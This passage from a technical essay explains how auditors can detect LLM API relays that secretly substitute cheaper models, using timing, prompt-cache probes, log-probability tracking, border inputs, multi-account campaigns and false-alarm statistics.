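where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, this gives the correct total of 8.0 billion. If the timing suggested 48 layers, an error of 50%, the estimate would be 11.5 billion.

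An error of that size was normal. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of layer and parameter counts were off by about 50% on average, even when the width estimate was accurate. For smaller models, the error was often above 100%. Some estimates were closer, such as the parameter count of Qwen2.5-7B, which was off by 14%. The Qwen 3.5 models needed a separate calibration because some of their layers process long prompts more efficiently.

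Even a rough estimate might distinguish a 70-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one, if the auditor knew the hardware. Ellis and colleagues did know it, and they sent one request at a time. Without knowing the hardware, an auditor who sees reading time rise twice as steeply as it does for a 32-layer model of the same width can't tell whether the model has 64 layers or has 32 and runs on a chip half as fast. The researchers transferred their calibration between two types of NVIDIA GPU with similar errors, but only by timing other models on the new hardware. A relay's customer who tried this would have to trust the relay about which other models they were timing.

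Estimating the width is also an obstacle, because it requires log probabilities and typically took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. An auditor with an official account could skip this step and compare how steeply reading time rises with prompt length at the relay and at the official endpoint. This would cancel out the relay's fixed 80 ms delay, which affects short and long prompts equally, but not a difference in hardware.

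### Finding a shared prompt cache

Timing is much more convincing evidence when the tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Many services store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. The first token of the later response then arrives sooner, and Yan and Zhang cite reductions of up to 73%.

To find out whether customers share a cache, a tester can send long, unusual prompts from one account and then send them again from another. If the second account repeatedly gets a faster first token for these prompts than for comparable new ones, the accounts probably share a cache. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues used response times to find shared prompt caches.

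The new prompts go to the same service over the same route, so the tester can use them as the comparison without knowing how fast the model or its hardware should be. Mixing old and new prompts at random spreads the effects of busy periods over both groups. A tester looking for a substitute has no such comparison, because they can't tell a relay to use the genuine model for half the requests.

Caching also makes it harder to compare the response times of honest services. The official API may have stored a customer's earlier prompt, while a relay that rotates among many accounts may send the next request through an account with no stored copy. In GateScope's long conversations with GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI's API reported 48.7% of the input as cached, while one gateway reported only 4.2%. If those figures are accurate, that gateway would often take longer to produce the first token even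 when it used the genuine model.

Ellis and colleagues repeated one passage to reach the required prompt length, so each longer prompt began with the text of a shorter one. This would also cause problems on a service with a prompt cache, where an auditor would need fresh text for each prompt.

### The response times at ten gateways

In GateScope, Lin and colleagues also sent the same questions to ten commercial gateways and the official APIs and recorded the spread of response times. They expected a gateway that switches between models to show more variation, perhaps with separate peaks for the fast and slow models.

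GPT-4o's median response time for a mathematics question was 5.57 seconds at OpenAI's API, 2.78 seconds at the fastest gateway and 12.49 seconds at the slowest. The slowest was also the gateway whose GPT-5 answers the classifier had recognised least often. Substituting a cheaper, smaller model would not by itself explain the slow responses, since a smaller model should normally be faster.

The set-up would limit any conclusion. Lin and colleagues measured from one location, so a gateway may have looked slow only because it was far away or had a poor connection to it. They also recorded the total duration, which depends on the length of the answer as well as the speed of the model. Their software could retry a failed request up to 15 times, and the recorded time included the failed attempts and the waiting. This effect is visible in the results for GPT-5, where the longest recorded time at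 the official API was 1,695 seconds even though the software gave up on each attempt after 900 seconds.

Lin and colleagues accordingly treat response time as a supporting signal that can't identify a cause. But the published numbers have a more basic problem. Dividing the slowest time by the fastest gives almost the same result for all eleven services in the GPT-4o table:

| Questions | Official API, fastest and slowest | Slowest gateway, fastest and slowest | Slowest divided by fastest, all eleven services |
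|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.67 s and 121.84 s | 5.99 s and 273.38 s | 45.5 to 45.8 |
| Science | 1.72 s and 15.56 s | 3.30 s and 29.85 s | 9.02 to 9.06 |
| Recent events | 1.38 s and 8.29 s | 4.74 s and 28.49 s | 5.98 to 6.03 |
| Geography | 0.77 s and 6.33 s | 2.25 s and 18.50 s | 8.18 to 8.27 |

Independent measurements would probably not produce this. The slowest time in a sample often comes from a single delayed request, perhaps one that was retried, while the fastest comes from a different request made when traffic was light, so the two times are unrelated. If the slowest mathematics answer at one gateway had taken 10% longer, the ratio there would have been about 50.

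A gateway that added a fixed delay but otherwise behaved exactly like the official API would have a different ratio of slowest to fastest response time. Adding 80 ms to the official geography times gives 0.85 and 6.41 seconds, which lowers the ratio from 8.2 to 7.5. No gateway in the table has a ratio that low, and three have the same fastest and slowest geography times as the official API, to a hundredth of a second.

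For mathematics, the slowest gateway's minimum, median, 90th-percentile, 99th-percentile and maximum response times are all 2.24 times the official ones. The ratio in the mathematics results for GPT-4o-mini is also nearly constant, at about 14.4 for every gateway.

Each gateway's times look like the official times multiplied by a constant, but that doesn't fit the whole table either. Lin and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Multiplying every time by the same number would leave it unchanged, yet for mathematics it ranges from 0.25 to 1.10. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, and until someone does, the table is not usable evidence that one gateway was faster or more stable than another. The problem doesn't show that GateScope's other results are wrong, but it is a good reason to check them against the materials the team has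 published.

### Why a model has no equivalent of a ping

The DNS delay test used ping as a control, because a ping travels most of the same path as a DNS query. Tests of hosted models have no equivalent control. Even with ping as a control, the DNS test flagged networks that were passing queries on to the real server.

A relay's customer can roughly estimate the time taken by the network and the relay's first check by sending a request with an invalid key, which the relay should reject at once. Subtracting this from the time to first token leaves the time spent on queueing, reading the prompt and any further travel to the model. But the customer has no standard calculation to run on the same hardware, in the same queue, that would show how long the genuine model would have taken. The official endpoint is the closest available comparison, but its hardware and load may differ.

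An honest host's speed also varies. Hosts process requests in batches to use their processors efficiently, and each token can take longer when the batch is full. The same model may therefore generate text more slowly on a busy afternoon than at night.

Speculative decoding, another common technique, makes the speed depend on the text. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, keeping those that fit its own probabilities. If a round takes 30 ms and the large model accepts all four drafted tokens and adds one, the customer receives five tokens at an average of 6 ms each. If it accepts only one and adds one, the average is 15 ms. A routine piece of code could therefore arrive more than twice as fast as an unusual sentence from the same model. With the standard checking method, the output has the same probabilities as the large model's, so the customer still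 gets what the host advertised.

A dishonest relay can also disguise its speed by adding delays. Alhazbi and colleagues assume that a relay won't do this because random delays would annoy its customers. That assumption is doubtful when the substitute is faster than the advertised model, since customers who paid for the slower model already expect its pace.

Yan and Zhang built a system that does something very similar for a legitimate purpose, to stop customers from detecting shared caches. Their gateway delays some fast answers so that they look like answers without a cache hit. It chooses a plausible time to first token and delays every piece of the answer by the same amount. If it delayed only the first piece, the pieces waiting behind it would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. In their tests, the success of three published timing attacks fell nearly to the level of guessing.

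In the earlier example, the relay with the smaller model could delay its first token by 250 ms to match the honest relay's 640 ms. It would also have to release the remaining tokens every 20 ms instead of every 8 ms. The model would finish at its normal speed and go on to other requests while the relay sent the stored text, so the disguise would take almost no extra computing.

Like a DNS interceptor, a relay can't remove delay, because if it forwards each request to the official endpoint, it can't deliver a token before that endpoint has produced it. A relay that consistently finishes long answers in half the time the fastest official ones take is therefore probably getting them from somewhere else. That could still be a cloud company licensed to host the same model, or a faster class of service from the same provider. If the model is open, the relay may be running it on better hardware.

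### Using timing to direct other tests

An auditor can still use timing to decide where to look more closely. If a relay's inter-token time suddenly halves while the official endpoint's stays the same, it is sensible to repeat a test such as KBF, though new hardware would explain the change as well as a new model would. An auditor with many endpoints and a small budget could start with those whose speed differs most from the official endpoint's. Endpoints with normal speed should still be tested, because a relay can easily add delay.

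Response times may be most useful for detecting partial substitution. Suppose a relay sends 20 of 100 requests to a faster model. The genuine model contradicts the reference on 4% of factual questions and the substitute on 44%. The overall mismatch rate is 12%, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the inter-token times fall into two clear groups, the auditor can calculate a separate rate for each, which would be 44% for the fast answers and 4% for the slow ones.

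An honest relay may use two data centres, so response times that fall into two groups are not by themselves evidence of two models. But if both centres run the same model with the same settings, their mismatch rates should be about the same. The evidence comes from the facts in the answers, which the timing only sorts into groups.

The auditor has to make sure that differences between the questions don't create the groups of fast and slow answers. Pouryousef and colleagues could identify the type of task from the response traffic alone 67% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, and timing was the most informative kind of feature. Code and mathematics may therefore arrive with different timing from a summary even when one model writes all of them. The auditor can control for this by sending each question many times and comparing the fast and slow answers to the same question. Speculative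 decoding can still distort the comparison, because a predictable answer may arrive faster than an unusual one. If a relay evens out its delivery times, there will be no groups to compare.

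## Whether many locations, accounts and dates would reveal more

In the DNS studies, a tester could detect an interceptor only by sending a query along a path that crossed it. The interceptors were in particular home routers, providers and countries, so queries sent from elsewhere did not cross them. At the rate Wei and Heidemann measured in 2020, a tester would have needed about 170 randomly chosen vantage points for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Few testers could have used that many without RIPE Atlas.

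A relay is easier to find, because every customer's requests go to it. Testing from a second location reveals more only if the relay treats customers differently by location. It could, since it receives the internet address each request comes from, but it could also use other criteria. Miao and colleagues mention the prompt, the service tier, system load and suspicion of an audit as possible grounds for choosing which model receives a request.

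### Price groups and accounts

The best evidence of unequal treatment is that KBF flagged platforms' cheap tiers for Claude Opus 4.6 far more often than their expensive ones. Many relays divide their supply into groups with different prices. Wu and colleagues tested only the default group, or the one recommended to individual developers, and left out routes that customers pay to unlock, so their result for a relay may not hold for customers in its other groups.

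In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined how open-source relay software chooses which model-provider account to charge for a request. By default, none of the five programs they ran based this choice on which customer had sent the request. The programs chose by model, group, provider or route, and three could pick a different account for every request. If an operator keeps these defaults, two customers in the same group draw on the same pool of provider accounts, so a second test account in that group adds little beyond extra requests.

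But an operator can change the defaults. All five programs can reserve a provider account for particular customers, so an operator who spots a tester could give that tester the genuine model. The number of test accounts then matters more than the number of requests. Suppose a relay serves a substitute to 20% of its accounts, chosen at random, and the genuine model to the rest. A tester who sends 500 requests from one account has a 20% chance of receiving any substituted answers. With 100 requests from each of five accounts, the chance is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the relay instead sends a random 20% of every account's requests to the substitute, the two plans work equally well.

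This calculation assumes that the test accounts are a fair sample. If a relay serves every new customer the genuine model for a month, ten new accounts will all pass. Older accounts with ordinary traffic would be a better test, but they take time to build up.

Sun and colleagues' main experiment also offers a way to check whether two relay accounts lead to the same provider account. The first account sends a long random prompt, the second sends the same prompt, the first repeats it, and the second sends an unrelated one. If the relay reports no cached tokens for the first and last requests but many for the two in between, the second account has reused what the first one stored. On two relays running Sub2API, this pattern appeared in only 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid attempts, perhaps because the relays spread requests over many provider accounts. The check works only if the relay reports these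 numbers truthfully.

A service can also change how it treats an account during a test. One relay disabled three of Wu and colleagues' keys after safety refusals, for reasons the team could not determine. Another changed the team's access partway through, so the team had to discard the incomplete results.

### What is known about location

No study appears to have tested which models relays serve from many network locations. Lin and colleagues measured from one fixed location and listed continuous monitoring from several locations as future work. Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States, so a relay that gave American addresses the genuine model and everyone else a substitute could have passed all their accuracy tests.

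The closest published work, *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026), measured speed. It placed clients in seven of Amazon's cloud regions. Every 15 minutes, the clients timed 40 short requests to Claude 3 Haiku in each of six regions. They ran for three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026, collecting more than 900,000 response times.

The median delay generally grew with distance, but the slowest responses depended more on where the model ran. For clients in London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile delay was lowest when they used a model on another continent, not the one in their own region. Connection times stayed steady, so the likely cause is queueing in busy data centres. In London the median delay also rose during the local daytime. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) likewise found that response times varied between days and between three regions. Neither study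 tested which model had answered.

Honest services can also differ by region. Amazon Bedrock and Fireworks AI, which both host models, can send a request to any of several regions, according to *HACO* (2026). *Beyond Training* notes that Anthropic lets customers choose US-only or global processing. A tester should use the same region setting for the official reference throughout, or a difference in hardware may look like a difference between relays.

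A new internet address may not make the tester look like a customer from another country. For its usage study *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter used billing location to determine where customers were because it considered address data imprecise. OpenRouter did this for analysis, not to choose models, but a relay could sort its customers the same way. An account with an American card would then look American wherever the tester connected from.

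I would vary the price group and the date first, then the account, and start with only two or three locations. Results have already differed by price and date. Nobody has shown that location matters, but it hasn't been studied properly, so a small check is worthwhile.

### Following one endpoint over time

Repeated testing is the best developed of these options. Wu and colleagues found in a retest that some flags change within weeks. But two audits can't show when a change happened, and running a full audit every hour would be expensive.

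Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made hourly checks cheap. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, sends the single letter "x" and requests one token along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages from two periods:

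S = (1/n) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

a(i) and b(i) are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the first and second periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens. If three tokens average −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 in the first period and −0.25, −1.8 and −4.5 in the second, the absolute differences are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and their mean, S, is 0.25. To judge whether S could be due to chance, the method shuffles the answers between the periods, as Model Equality Testing does.

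The team tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which one training example slightly adjusts the model's weights. Given a randomly chosen altered model and an unaltered one, the method scored the altered one higher about 91.5% of the time. Model Equality Testing did so 67% of the time. LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning, was harder to detect because one step changed the weights only about 1/3,000 as much. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

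The team then followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Combined observation time was 42.8 years, or roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons. A 5% threshold would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, so they reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. For one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text.

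The method works only where an API returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. Access can also disappear. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Following an endpoint with text alone

Border-input tracking needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens almost tie for first place. If the first token's score is higher by *d*, and no other token comes close, the model picks it with probability

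p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and a tiny change in the model raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. A change too small to noticeably affect ordinary answers can therefore make a model that chose each token half the time almost always choose the same one.

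To find such prompts, the method sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce different answers. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline. Each later check sends five prompts three times each. One prompt would not be enough, because a prompt with two equally likely output tokens gives the same answer all three times in 25% of checks. All five prompts would do this in only about 0.1% of checks.

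The team searched 131 commercial endpoints and found usable prompts for 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One of these was at Together AI, whose changelog shows that it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Together AI had announced the switch, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would still have been using another model under the old name.

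Checking these endpoints hourly would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. But the team chose cheap endpoints, so the trial is weak evidence about flagship models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

Like other monitoring over time, neither method can establish which model was there at the start. A tester also cannot identify the model behind a relay just by using border inputs found on the official endpoint. Border inputs coincided more often when two companies served the same model than when they served different ones, but the overlap was far from complete.

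A tester could get some evidence of whether the relay serves the official model by tracking the relay and the official endpoint over the same period, though nobody seems to have tried this. If the official model changed and the relay's answers shifted the same day, the relay would probably be forwarding requests to it. If the relay's answers stayed the same, they might be coming from another model or an older version. Such opportunities may be rare, since the log-probability study found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation.

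### How a campaign could work

A campaign that combined these ideas might proceed as follows:

1. The tester writes down the model, settings, price groups, questions, number of requests and rule for a flag before collecting anything. The number of requests should depend on the smallest share of substitution that the tester wants to detect.
2. Several people open accounts independently, with their own payment details, and use them for ordinary work for a few weeks.
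3. Software sends each question to the relay and the official endpoint at nearly the same time, with the same settings. A second official account answers the questions too, as a control.
4. The software picks the times at random, covering busy and quiet hours, and mixes the questions with ordinary requests. Lin and colleagues left at least two hours between repeats of a question to reduce the effects of caching.
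5. Each account takes turns at each location. If one account always tests from Virginia and another always from Singapore, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the account or the place.
6. The tester applies the rule without changing it, then retests every flagged relay on another date with new questions and a new official sample.

An official control, which compares the official service with itself, is easy to leave out, and Wu and colleagues' retest had no dedicated one. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes an audit that included this control. The official service passed, while all six third-party routes to the model differed from it, even after a correction for multiple tests. The control makes a fault in the test a less likely explanation, though the differences could still come from settings or software.

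Fresh official samples matter because the official service can malfunction too. A fault at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, according to the border-input study, and went undetected for weeks. A tester using older samples might have blamed the fault on an honest relay.

### False alarms across many audits

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, auditing 100 honest relays once each produces five false flags on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. If a relay has to fail two independent audits to be flagged, the expected number of false flags falls to 100 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25. But this rule also misses more dishonest relays, because a test that detects them 80% of the time will flag the same one twice only 64% of the time.

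That tradeoff is usually worthwhile. If 10 of 100 relays substitute the model, 36% of a single audit's flags are wrong. If two flags are required, the audits identify an average of 6.4 relays that substitute the model and about 0.2 that don't, so about 3% of the relays identified are wrongly accused.

The improvement depends on the two errors being independent. Suppose ten of the 90 honest relays add a system prompt that makes the test flag them 80% of the time. Both audits would then flag an average of 6.4 of those ten, and about half of all the flags would be wrong. A retest removes errors due to chance, but not those whose cause is present both times. To identify those, the tester would need a different kind of test, or an explanation from the relay.

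Comparisons that share a reference are also not independent. If the official sample is unusually good one day by chance, every relay compared with it looks worse, and several can be flagged for that reason alone.

Testing more accounts on more dates creates more chances to wrongly flag an honest relay. Four accounts tested on three dates give 12 audits. If the audits are independent, an honest relay has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Requiring at least three failures before flagging a relay lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 2%, but a relay that cheats only one of the four accounts might then escape detection. If the tester suspects this, it is better to judge the accounts separately and use a stricter threshold for each audit, such as 0.4% (5% divided by 12).

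### Looking for a server log

Even a well-designed measurement campaign has no equivalent of B-Root's log, because the model provider holds the record of which requests arrived. The options below are mostly inferred from how these services work, since no published study seems to have checked a commercial relay this way.

A tester could sometimes use their own account with the provider. According to OpenRouter's *BYOK* page, customers can supply their own provider keys, which OpenRouter then uses for requests to that provider. The tester's account should show the usage, and Amazon Bedrock also gives account holders request logs. If a request appears in these records with the right model and token count, it almost certainly reached the provider.

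This checks only requests sent with the tester's key, and other customers' requests may take a different route. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, two OpenRouter customers could reuse each other's cached prompts in all five trials when OpenRouter supplied the provider account, but in none when they used their own keys. An unofficial relay that makes money by selling access has little reason to let customers use their own keys, and giving it a valuable key would be unwise.

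OpenRouter also reports which company served each request and lists any fallback attempts. These reports help find honest mistakes, but they are no better as evidence against a dishonest relay than a server ID that anyone can copy, because the relay writes the reports.

Liu and colleagues put a random code in each DNS query. A tester could similarly put one in a prompt and ask Anthropic to search its records for it. Anthropic would have to keep the prompt or a searchable hash of it, and to answer questions about someone else's account. A missing code would not prove substitution, because Claude also runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds, whose logs Anthropic may not hold. Companies have been reluctant to answer even when asked for much less. When the log-probability team asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details.

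Gu and colleagues looked for prompt caches shared by customers in different organisations. If a provider has such a cache, a tester could in principle send a unique long prompt through the relay and then repeat it from an official account with that provider. A cache hit would show that the prompt had already reached the provider. This won't work for the models that unofficial relays mostly sell, because OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace or organisation.

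The remaining option is to run the receiving end of the connection, as Liu and colleagues did with their DNS servers. Sun and colleagues did this for relay software by placing an observer between each program and the real provider to record every outgoing request and the model that served it. A team could extend this by making its own relay swap the model on a known share of requests and counting how many swaps a fingerprint test detects. That would be a good measure of the test's detection rate, but it would not show what a commercial relay does. With an open model, a team could also offer its own server as a supplier to a relay that accepts outside hosts, though the team would see only the requests the relay sent there.

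### Cost, permission and the risk of a false accusation

Tokens are a small part of the cost. One relay charged Wu and colleagues $1.20 for 373 calls in their second round. Auditing 20 relays with four accounts each on three dates would take 240 audits, or about $160 at KBF's $0.67 for an audit of GPT-6 Astra, plus the cost of the official samples. Miao and colleagues estimate less than five cents for the 250 relay requests in one of their audits. Deposits could cost more than the tokens, since 80 accounts at $15 each would tie up $1,200. People's time is probably the largest expense. In the second round alone, two members of Wu's team each labelled 234 different answers by hand.

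Permission can be harder to get than funding. A company's terms of service may forbid multiple accounts, shared keys or automated testing, so testers have to read the terms of both the relay and the official provider. When one relay served Claude Opus 5 only to a particular coding program, Wu and colleagues left it out of the retest rather than try to get around the restriction.

Existing customers could provide many of the accounts, much as volunteers host RIPE Atlas probes. These accounts already have ordinary histories, and a central team with official access could supply the questions and reference answers. This would also help customers who can't open an official account. The volunteers would not be a random sample, because people who suspect their relay are more likely to join. A relay operator could also join and learn the questions, so the team would have to replace the questions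 often.

A false accusation could drive customers away from an honest relay, and the operator can't easily disprove a statistical result. Before naming a relay, a tester should send the operator the questions, answers, times and account details behind the result. The operator has records of what the relay sent upstream, which the tester lacks. An honest operator could produce the provider's request numbers and bills for those minutes, and the provider could confirm them with the operator's consent.
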